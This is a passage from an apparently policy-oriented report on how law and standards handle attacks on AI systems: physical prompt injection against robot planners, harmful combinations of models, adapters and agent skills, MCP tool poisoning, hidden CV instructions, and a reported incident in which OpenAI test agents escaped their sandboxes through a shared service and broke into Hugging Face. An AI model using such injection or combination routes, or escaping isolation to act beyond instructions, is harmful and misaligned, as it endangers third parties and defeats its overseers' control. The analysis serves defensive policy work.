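*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found lower success rates than Burbano and colleagues did. It tested 20 kinds of written instruction in 5,670 trials, and the instructions succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-4o, 29% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% against Qwen3-VL. Burbano and colleagues had optimised the wording and appearance of their signs, which probably explains much of the difference. Instructions that claimed to come from someone in authority worked on all three models. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) covers teams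 of robots, but only in simulation, and the model received the text of the sign directly instead of through a camera.

Three simple defences reduced the written instructions' success rate by 75% to 100%. One of them, hiding text from the model, could stop a robot from reading labels it needs. Burbano and colleagues raise a similar objection for vehicles, which have to obey signs held up by road workers.

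### A misleading sign in a warehouse

Suppose a Dutch warehouse uses a wheeled robot with two arms to move boxes, and a vision-language model decides when the robot may enter an aisle. A former employee tapes up a paper sign telling robots that an aisle is clear. The robot drives in and breaks a worker's leg.

| Instrument | From when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The machine and its movement, and the model as part of the control system |
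| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | The network connection and the software |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | No clear date for machinery | The model, if the system is high-risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Harm from the movement, whichever part was defective |
| ISO 10218:2025 | February 2025 (voluntary) | Industrial robot arms, their movement, and network security where it affects safety |
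| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | Machines that must actively balance, and their movement |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | 1971 | Hazards to workers, including dangerous movements |
| China's humanoid-robot standards | Framework in early 2026, with individual standards to follow | Parts, whole robots, computing and safety |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering the sign. Where appropriate to the risks, it requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that create a hazard. The former employee is a third party, and after Burbano and colleagues' experiments a manufacturer could hardly call such a sign unforeseeable. EU legislators adopted this wording in June 2023, more than two years before the paper on those experiments appeared, and the requirement will start to apply at least 446 days after the paper's appearance.

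The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. That would not have protected the worker, because the aisle was part of the robot's normal workspace. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If it does and it performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the product. If a separate scanner performs the safety function and the model only plans routes, the manufacturer can often do the assessment itself.

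The Cyber Resilience Act fits the sign less well because the former employee never accessed the robot's network or software. The Act requires manufacturers to limit weaknesses at a product's external interfaces, though, and a lawyer could argue that a camera is such an interface. The Act's reporting duty may matter sooner because it already applies, while the design requirements do not. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, so a manufacturer that learned of the sign might have to notify the authorities.

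Article 15(5) of the AI Act could well cover the sign, but the 2026 amendments appear to have taken machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left the Commission to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, the robot's manufacturer cannot rely on the postponed dates for other products. The developer of the underlying model may have separate testing duties, but those concern the model in general rather than this robot's behaviour in the aisle.

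None of these three laws directly compensates the worker. The Product Liability Directive lets him claim compensation if he shows that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury. He doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and a court must consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

The manufacturer could not reduce its liability to him just because the former employee also contributed to the accident. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the robot, but each published experiment with printed signs weakens that defence. The warehouse could not claim for crushed stock under the directive, which compensates only people.

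Robot standards are more practical. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the workplaces that use them, including stopping functions and limits on speed and force. If a scanner that the model cannot override stops the robot whenever someone is close, the sign may still mislead the model, but the robot won't injure the worker's leg. The standard applies to the arms but not the wheeled base, which would need a different one, and it includes no test of the model's judgement.

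An automatic stop is harder to design for a two-legged robot, because the robot may fall on someone if it loses power. ISO is therefore preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for machines that have to balance. The standard could address falls but still not address attacks that use signs to mislead a robot.

The World Economic Forum counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards for physical AI systems, most of them designed for predictable machines without AI. A manufacturer could follow several of them without ever testing how its robot responds to a misleading sign.

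If the accident happened in the United States, the main workplace law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, would apply to the warehouse as the employer. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, whether the hazard comes from a forklift or a language model. But the regulator would have to show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. This would be much easier to show for a missing scanner than for a model that was too easy to mislead.

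China's framework for humanoid robots covers more than any of the foreign standards, with sections on components, complete robots, computing, and safety and ethics. But it is mainly a plan for which standards to write. A wheeled warehouse robot might fall outside the rules for humanoids, although the framework covers "embodied intelligence" more generally. How well the framework protects against misleading signs will depend on the tests in the individual standards.

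### Whether none of 36 attacks is covered

Failure-First, a research project on attacks against robots and other embodied systems, makes a much more sweeping claim. Failure-First's *Zero of 36* (2026), an analysis from March, concludes that no jurisdiction fully regulates any of 36 families of attack. The project compared the families with laws, guidance and standards from the EU, Australia, the United States and international bodies, using a four-level scale:

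- **Covered:** a rule explicitly requires testing or mitigation for that kind of attack.
- **Partial:** a general obligation could apply, but nothing specific does.
- **Voluntary:** only non-binding guidance exists.
- **Gap:** nothing addresses the attack.

It rated no family as fully covered, three as partly covered under Article 15(5), and the other 33 as having no specific coverage anywhere. The project sells related services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, though that does not make the finding wrong.

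By Failure-First's own definition, a general obligation should earn a "partial" rating. The project describes Australia's workplace-safety duties as binding and enforceable for employers who use AI, and those duties would apply to a robot that injures a worker after almost any of the 36 attacks. Far more than three families should therefore count as partly covered.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names adversarial examples and requires measures against them, although the project also writes that the article does not name the kinds of attack in question. Patches that fool a camera therefore arguably meet the definition of "covered" for any high-risk system the article applies to. The analysis calls the AI Act's requirement the only binding one of its kind. This is contradicted by the provision on malicious attempts in the Machinery Regulation, which the analysis lists among the laws it checked,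 though that provision did not yet apply in March.

Some of the 36 families are not attacks in the ordinary sense. One is harm caused by safety mechanisms themselves, and another is a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, neither of which needs an attacker. Failure-First counted 24 families in another report based on figures from the same month. The total depends so much on how the project divides the subject that it is a poor measure of how much the law leaves out.

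The most important of several gaps in the laws is that none of the instruments in the table appears to set a test for how a robot must move when someone tries to mislead its model. The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer's robot to withstand malicious attempts but sets no limit on how many misleading signs it may obey. As with altered road signs, an authority would have to decide after the fact what counts as a failure.

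The rules are also weaker when the attacker is the robot's owner. Requirements to guard against third parties trying to interfere with a robot don't cover a man who jailbreaks his own to frighten a neighbour. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse, but it is unclear how far that duty covers owners who deliberately defeat the safeguards. The neighbour could sue him or call the police, but neither would require the manufacturer to make later robots harder to jailbreak.

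Rules for household robots in the United States also have gaps. Workplace law protects employees, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous robot, but it would face the same problem that NHTSA faces with altered signs.

Failure-First is more persuasive about who could run the tests. In March 2026, it found that no single institution had the mandate, methods and enforcement powers to test robots against attacks. Government AI institutes mostly tested text, while workplace and vehicle regulators understood machines but looked for faults instead of attacks. The project proposes that the AI institutes develop the tests, independent laboratories run them and workplace regulators enforce the results.

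That would avoid the years it takes to build a new agency. Testing would add costs and could delay useful robots, so it makes sense to start with robots that work close to people. The laboratories would have to record what the robot's arms do as well as what its model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol would have received a perfect score on Sun and colleagues' five tasks in a text-only test.

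## Systems built from several models, tools and add-ons

A system that developers or users assemble from several models, add-ons, tools or agents can fail even if every part passes its own safety test. Similarly, a robot's model can pass a text-only test and still move the robot dangerously.

Suppose a man gives his AI assistant two add-ons. One sells his unwanted belongings online and tells interested buyers where to collect them. The other answers his email while he is on holiday and says when he will be back. A burglar writes to ask about a bicycle and gets both replies. A tester would find nothing wrong with either reply, but together they tell the burglar which house is empty and until when.

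Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, express the difficulty like this:

E = G(A ⊕ B) ∖ (G(A) ∪ G(B))

G(A) is the set of all action sequences that add-on A makes possible by itself, and G(A ⊕ B) is the set of all sequences that A and B make possible together. E contains the sequences in G(A ⊕ B) that neither add-on makes possible alone. "Give the address, then give the dates" is in E, so testing the add-ons separately will not reveal it.

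*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities, two harmless ones and a forbidden one that requires both. Testing parts separately therefore can't guarantee that a system is safe, but regulators can't tell from the proof how often real combinations fail.

Software engineers have studied similar failures since at least 1995, according to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), and look for them by testing combinations of settings. AI systems are harder to test this way because their parts often exchange ordinary language, which a model may mistake for instructions.

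### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

An attacker can combine models from developers who have no connection to each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks with a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model can do the difficult part but refuses the harmful one, while a weak model will attempt both but usually gets the difficult part wrong.

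The researchers used 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a particular security flaw. They had a strong model, Claude 3 Opus, write a secure program and a weak model, Llama 2 70B, add the flaw. Together the models completed 43% of the tasks. Alone, Claude 3 Opus completed none and Llama 2 70B completed 2%, or 3.3% when it did the two steps separately. Another model, GPT-4, judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but marking errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

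These models are now obsolete, but the method did not depend on a fault in any of them. Claude answered an ordinary programming question as its developer intended, and nobody attacked it. So a rule requiring resistance to jailbreaks would not have applied, and training Claude to refuse harmful requests more often would not have helped.

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, tested add-ons to a single model. An adapter is a small file that specialises a model by adjusting its parameters, and people often download several from public collections and use them together:

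W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

W₀ is the original model's parameters, and each ΔW is the change one adapter makes to them. Ding, a researcher at Mercedes-Benz, trained one adapter for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. The model still refused most harmful requests with either adapter alone, but not with both together. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
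|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 25% | 18% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 35% | 20% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 16% | 22% | 90% |

Under a second, stricter way of judging the answers, the figures in the last column were 48% to 69%. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 61% of requests with both adapters, but to 4% or 16% when Ding paired one of them with an unrelated coding adapter, depending on which one, so the danger came from that particular pair. All three models are small and fairly old. Ding did not measure how often a real user would install both adapters, though an attacker could advertise them as a set.

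Ding argues that no platform can check every combination. A collection of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 adapters make about 50 million pairs. If each test took a minute, 1,000 computers could test every pair in about five weeks, which a large company could afford. Testing every group of three would take the same computers more than 300 years. Testing only the combinations that people download most often would protect most users but miss an attack aimed at a few.

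Ding built the harmful pair on purpose, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for harmful pairs among 4,000 public "skills", packages of instructions and programs that teach an AI agent a task. They chose 560 pairs whose abilities complemented each other. Three security scanners passed about 98% of the skills when checking them individually. In one pair, the first skill loaded an agent's settings, including passwords, and the second sent data to outside addresses.

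When given harmless requests, 17% of the chosen pairs caused the harm the researchers were looking for, compared with 3% of random pairs. After the researchers reworded the skills, the chosen pairs caused this harm 52% of the time, and the scanners still passed 92% to 97% of the reworded skills.

The 3% figure is the most worrying because it suggests people could assemble a harmful pair by accident, but it needs confirmation from other researchers. The attacker in this study also chose the skills and wrote the request, and someone with that much control over an agent may not need such an indirect method. A more realistic attacker would have to persuade somebody else to install both skills.

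Tool poisoning is different because one part of the system is malicious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect models to outside tools. When an assistant connects, it reads a description of each tool. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these descriptions, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the assistant may then misuse a different, legitimate tool. The attack works without the poisoned tool ever running, so a tester who only runs that tool will find nothing wrong.

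*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 cases based on 353 real tools. The attack worked 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time on o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored or mishandled the hidden instruction without recognising it as an attack. These rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A platform can at least look for this attack by reading the tool descriptions, whereas nothing in either of Ding's adapters looked clearly harmful.

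### Fourteen months, depending on the start

In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the release of MCP to measure how far governments lag behind the technology. They count 14 months from that release to January 2026, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. They call this voluntary guidance the first government framework for agents.

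November 2024 to January 2026 is correctly counted as 14 months (397 to 456 days), but that count starts with a product's release, before anyone had published an attack on it. Zhang and colleagues date the disclosure of tool poisoning to April 2025 in their own timeline. Counting from then gives nine months (246 to 305 days).

Zhang and colleagues compare the 14 months with slower responses to older technologies, such as the six years between the first description of SQL injection and the first list of web risks from OWASP, a non-profit. The equivalent period for tool poisoning would be eight months, ending in December 2025, when OWASP published its list for agents. Their figure for mobile phones, about seven years, runs from the first iPhone to another OWASP list. Measured the same way, from release to OWASP list, MCP took 13 months.

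The response to agents was therefore quicker than the earlier ones by any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues reply that more damage can still occur during a shorter gap if the technology spreads faster, and MCP had more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025. That is a fair point about exposure, but the 14-month figure has a bigger weakness, which is that it measures the time until advice was issued rather than a binding rule. Apparently no binding rule names tool poisoning yet, so by that measure the gap is still open.

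### Who answers for the whole

| What the rule assesses | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The AI Act's testing duty for the most powerful general-purpose models | How the model behaves with other suppliers' add-ons |
| A product or system | Article 15 of the AI Act; the Cyber Resilience Act | Parts that a customer adds after the sale |
| A company | EN 18286 on quality management; California's SB 53 | Whether a particular combination is safe |

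Suppose a recruitment agency buys a screening system that ignores hidden text in CVs. The agency connects it to another company's translation add-on, which translates all the text in a file, including hidden text, and outputs it as ordinary text. An applicant hides an instruction in Polish to recommend him. The add-on translates the instruction and the screening system follows it, even though both suppliers can show excellent test results for their own products.

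Article 25 of the AI Act determines who is responsible when several companies are involved in a high-risk system such as this one. The agency takes over the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The add-on may well qualify, because it defeated the protection against hidden text. If it does, the screening company would no longer count as the provider of the modified system but would have to give the agency information and technical access.

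If the screening company had built in the translator itself, it would remain responsible for the whole system and would need a written agreement with the translator's supplier on the information and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exemption protects volunteers from paperwork they could not handle, but it could also cover many public add-ons of the kind examined in experiments by Ding and by Zhou and colleagues.

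It makes sense to hold the assembler responsible because nobody else knows which parts are in the system, but the assembler may also understand those parts least. A small agency that plugs in a translator may not realise that it has become the provider of a high-risk system, and it may have no way to test a model it cannot inspect. These duties do not yet apply to recruitment systems.

The rules on general-purpose models are even less likely to apply to the maker of an adapter. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies such a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Each of Ding's adapters had less than 0.5% as many trainable parameters as the model, so the computation used to train it would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

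Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to check that other suppliers' components do not compromise a product's security, and to keep a list of the main components. This covers the product as sold, but not necessarily what a customer installs later. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim against the manufacturer of a product or of a defective component. If no component was defective, the person can claim only against the manufacturer of the whole product, and a system that someone assembled at home may not have a manufacturer.

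### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and no outside attacker had told them to break in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) describes the state's later complaint. According to the complaint, the agents could all fetch software from one shared service, which OpenAI had misconfigured. They used it to exchange messages and, on 9 July, to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used a makeshift message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days. Isolating each agent had achieved little because the shared service connected them.

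AI agents carried out the breach, and nobody had attacked the agents themselves. It is still a useful test of how quickly governments can respond when a system built from several components does harm. Times in the table start from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces that the agents were its own | 21 July | 5 |
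| Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records | 3 August | 18 |
| Alabama demands documents by subpoena | 20 August | 35 |
| Members of a US Senate subcommittee send questions | 9 September | 55 |
| News of the first private lawsuit | 29 September | 75 |
| California demands information by subpoena | 30 September | 76 |
| US agencies publish incident practices | 16 October | 92 |
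| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 123 |
| European Commission receives the company's replies | 24 November | 131 |

The state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports the senators' letters. A public interest law group filed the private suit, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop further hacking, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

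California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

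The complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. When that article appeared, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

The European response is at an earlier stage. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission, which had until then only asked for information, planned formal proceedings that month or in January. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, which has exemptions for research, covers the incidents. In favor of coverage, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*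 notes that the duties in Article 55 extend to risks that arise during development.

The US incident practices came 92 days after the breach, but work on them began before it, so that figure overstates how quickly the agencies responded. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices carry out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and build on the NIST workshop of May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the problem in *AI Incident Management* on 14 May, two months before the breach. Counted from the end of July 2025, the work took at least 442 days, though the breach may have made it more urgent. The practices also exclude actions that an attacker directs, so they would not cover a poisoned tool.

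### Whether the speed would carry over

The response was probably fast largely because the victim and the culprit were both known. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public within days. OpenAI then admitted responsibility, and it held the records that investigators wanted. The attorneys general knew whom to write to without having to find out which of several suppliers had caused the failure. They could also use consumer-protection and nuisance laws that did not mention AI agents.

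The breach also looked like an ordinary computer crime to the victim, since the agents used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw. Many attacks on composed systems would not look like a crime to their victims. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March 2026 filings that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In the recruitment example, nobody breaks in, because the translator and the screening system do only what the agency has allowed, and the rejected applicants have no reason to suspect anything.

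If the agency discovered the trick, the translator's supplier could say its translation was accurate. The screening company could say its product ignores hidden text, and the agency could say it relied on both. An authority would have to reconstruct the whole exchange to know whom to question. It might also need records from three companies, perhaps in three countries.

However, a known victim and culprit may not be enough. Anthropic also admitted during the summer that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. KultureGeek attributes this to a configuration error at Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic, so responsibility was split between Anthropic and its supplier. The Commission has questioned both Anthropic and OpenAI, but California has sued only OpenAI. The number of agents involved and the publicity probably affected the response too, and one breach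 is too little evidence to separate these causes.

Governments could make attacks on composed systems easier to investigate without waiting for every combination to be tested. They could require businesses that use AI for important decisions to record which add-ons a system loaded and which one supplied each piece of text. In the recruitment example, the record would show that the instruction to recommend the applicant came from the translator. This would give the authority a starting point, though it would still have to decide whether the agency should have tested the two products together.

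## Whether attacks on AI should be a risk category of their own

Even with a record of which add-on supplied each piece of text, an authority would have to decide what kind of event it was investigating. It could treat a hidden instruction in a CV as a computer-security breach, as a fault in a recruitment product or as something that needs its own rules. Using an existing category shortens the response delay because its rules apply from the first day, while a new category needs definitions, reporting forms and trained staff before it can protect anyone. But officials who rely on an existing category may believe they have dealt with an attack that their procedures can't detect.

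### Three positions

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency. A tenant who wants a new kitchen tap hides an instruction in his request, and the agent moves the request to the top. The repair crew visits him before an elderly woman with a gas leak.

People who regard attacks on AI as ordinary cybersecurity would give the case to the association's security team, which already handles phishing emails and stolen passwords. Most participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* took this view and wanted to extend existing security processes and law to AI. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. It adds AI priorities to existing frameworks without replacing any, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity,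 Solicits Public Comment*. EU legislators also put attacks under cybersecurity in Article 15(5).

Others think AI needs separate treatment. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) considers existing incident-response frameworks inadequate for situations unique to AI, such as decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy classifies attacks on AI separately, but engineers can use a separate vocabulary without a separate law. NIST can therefore publish both the taxonomy and the draft profile without contradicting itself.

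On the third view, an attack is one possible cause of many kinds of harm. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses a single class, "AI incident", for events with intentional causes, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as data drift. A housing regulator who took this view would investigate the delayed gas repair the same way whether a hidden instruction or an ordinary error had caused it.

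Three widely used reference works classify attacks on AI differently. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks and puts prompt injection and data poisoning under information security, which also covers the use of AI to attack other computers. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent would also fall under the profile's entry for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

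The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, has a subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks. It separately records whether a person or an AI system caused each risk, whether the cause was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no category for attacks on models, which it discusses mainly in connection with safeguards.

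The tenant's trick doesn't fit that last division well, because he acted maliciously and the agent also malfunctioned. MIT's approach handles it better, because an official can look up every attack, or every danger to tenants, without deciding which description is correct.

### The argument for separation

One argument for a separate category is that a model learns its weaknesses during training, so they can't be traced to a faulty line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* attributes them to a complex interaction between training data and the training algorithm, which developers often can't predict before they have fully trained the model.

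But the same report's definition of a vulnerability includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. If a bank resets passwords for anyone who knows the customer's mother's maiden name, its security team would call this a vulnerability even if the code had no bugs. The origin of a weakness is therefore a poor reason to put it in a different category.

A better reason for a separate category is that developers often can't remove the weakness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Securing AI* that fixes to machine-learning systems often solve only part of the problem, cost a lot or make the system perform worse. If the housing association's supplier trained the agent to ignore instructions in repair requests, the agent might also ignore a tenant who writes "ring twice, I'm deaf".

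Security teams have long had to manage software that nobody will repair. CSET itself mentions Windows XP, which some organisations kept using after Microsoft stopped supporting it. Those organisations could disconnect the computers from the internet or limit what they controlled, much as David C advises for language models. The comparison is imperfect because XP users could buy a newer system without the old flaws, while no language model on sale is yet immune to prompt injection. This difference is a strong argument for different expectations about repairs, but not necessarily for a separate risk category.

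The attacks also often need no break-in, but neither does phishing, which security teams deal with every day. The tenant, for example, was entitled to submit a repair request, just as anyone may email a company or stand in front of a camera. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in their October practices, includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so the hidden instruction could qualify if the association's policies forbade it.

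It is hard to decide what counts as an attack. For example, a traveller's make-up might confuse an airport camera, or a tenant might write "URGENT!!!" above a request to fix a tap. A clerk would probably ignore the exclamation marks, but an AI agent might not. If the tenant's message counts as an attack, then so do similar messages from thousands of other impatient people.

The last step in the argument is that existing processes miss these attacks. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, most knowledge of the weaknesses came from researchers, security companies and developers' own tests, and nobody systematically tracked which models and datasets were vulnerable. Security teams often lacked the expertise to recognise an attack. CSET adds that a weakness may exist only in one customer's version of a model, so a warning from one customer may not help another.

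Training and better records could solve most of these problems. The workshop's participants did not think the differences justified separate processes, but they warned companies not to give AI work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

Their judgement deserves less weight now than when they made it. They met in July 2022, two months before Goodside demonstrated prompt injection, and their report described attacks on AI as mostly confined to research. CSET's observation that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail is also outdated, because prompt injection works in plain language and an attacker can reword a failed attempt.

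Developments since then support both sides. Security catalogues now list prompt injection as CWE-1427 and EchoLeak under a numbered entry, and neither required a new category. But NIST's 2026 workshop found that conventional monitoring may not capture the attack. A separate category would help only if it led to better monitoring, which security teams could also build under existing rules.

### Flaws that are hard to number

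Three connected systems record software flaws: the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for types of mistake, CVE for flaws in particular products and CVSS for their severity. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought CVE and CVSS were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities.

CWE adapted early, adding an entry for adversarial examples, CWE-1039, in March 2018, about 19 months before NIST's first draft taxonomy. The entry covers products that recognise things such as images or sounds but don't adequately detect or handle inputs altered to mislead them. As with CWE-1427, the wording implies that developers know how to do better, so it suits a careless mistake better than a weakness found even in careful developers' products.

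In March 2020, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on a weakness shared by models trained with gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model to reduce its error. CERT/CC called this a vulnerability in the algorithm and warned that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. The warning applied to nearly every modern image model, so a hospital's security manager could not respond by removing one faulty version.

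Such a weakness is harder to catalogue in CVE. Under numbering rules that took effect in August 2024, a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a product, and flaws that can be fixed independently get separate numbers. EchoLeak fits these rules because Microsoft could close one route by which data left one product. If the CVE programme gave a single number to all models that adversarial examples can fool, nobody could ever mark the entry as fixed. If it gave each model a number, the catalogue would fill with entries containing the same advice. And if a model were retrained every night, the version listed in its entry might no longer exist the next day.

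Severity is also difficult to score, because the harm depends on how people use the model. When only the integrity of a system's data or output is at risk, and the harm stays within that system, the basic CVSS score (version 3.1) is

score = 6.42·i + 8.22·v·k·p·u

rounded up to one decimal place. The harm to integrity, i, is 0.22 if low and 0.56 if high. The other four numbers are higher when an attack is easier. They measure how close the attacker must get (v), how complex the attack is (k), what privileges it needs (p) and whether another person has to do something (u).

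Suppose an altered picture makes an online photo app label a cat as a dog. The harm is low and the attack is easy, so the score is 1.41 + 3.89, or 5.3. Now suppose an impostor at a border gate wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the face-recognition model. The harm is high, but he has to prepare the glasses and stand at the gate. If the scorer chooses "physical" access, the closest option, and "high" complexity, the score is only 3.60 + 0.52, rounded up to 4.2.

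| Attack | Basic score | Score adjusted for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Photo app files a cat under "dogs" | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Border gate admits an impostor | 4.2 | 6.0 |

The adjusted scores are based on the assumption that integrity matters little to the photo app's users and a great deal at the border. CVSS allows this adjustment, and it ranks the two attacks sensibly. But the border agency has to make the calculation itself, and an agency that relied on the published scores could repair the wrong system first. Separate scales, such as the Jailbreak Rating Framework, can use criteria better suited to a particular kind of attack, though any scale still has to account for how people use the model.

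The three systems therefore work reasonably well for a flaw in a product but badly for a weakness that all models share. It makes sense to keep numbering product flaws, because this warns customers quickly. Standards and rules on use are better suited to shared weaknesses, and could, for instance, forbid a border agency from relying on a face-recognition model alone.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

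On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that separates attacks on AI agents from other failures. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote excludes actions that result from a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor, because an attacker directed them.

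The agencies compare control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face was the target.

Distinguishing attacks from an agent's own misbehaviour helps a developer decide what to do next. If an agent exceeds its limits without an attacker's help, other copies may do the same. According to the National Law Review, the practices recommend pausing similar agents, investigating whether they were involved, and avoiding repairs that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. If a hostile email caused the problem, the developer first has to find the email and stop other agents from reading it. Counting both kinds of incident together would also make it harder to tell whether agents were becoming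 more likely to exceed their instructions.

NIST may use a similar division in its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists attacks that target AI systems separately from the other harms. Jailbreaks would fit both Part A and Part B, because the user attacks the model's safeguards to misuse it.

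In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of injections and backdoors from the October practices a blind spot. He also objects that the practices are aimed at AI developers, although none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. By his account, four developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, and about half affected someone outside the developer's own company.

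Some victims learned of the incidents late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. He notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence could be gone before a victim knows to look. These cases show why prompt notice matters, but they are little help in judging the exclusion, because he presents them as unauthorised actions by agents, not attacks on agents.

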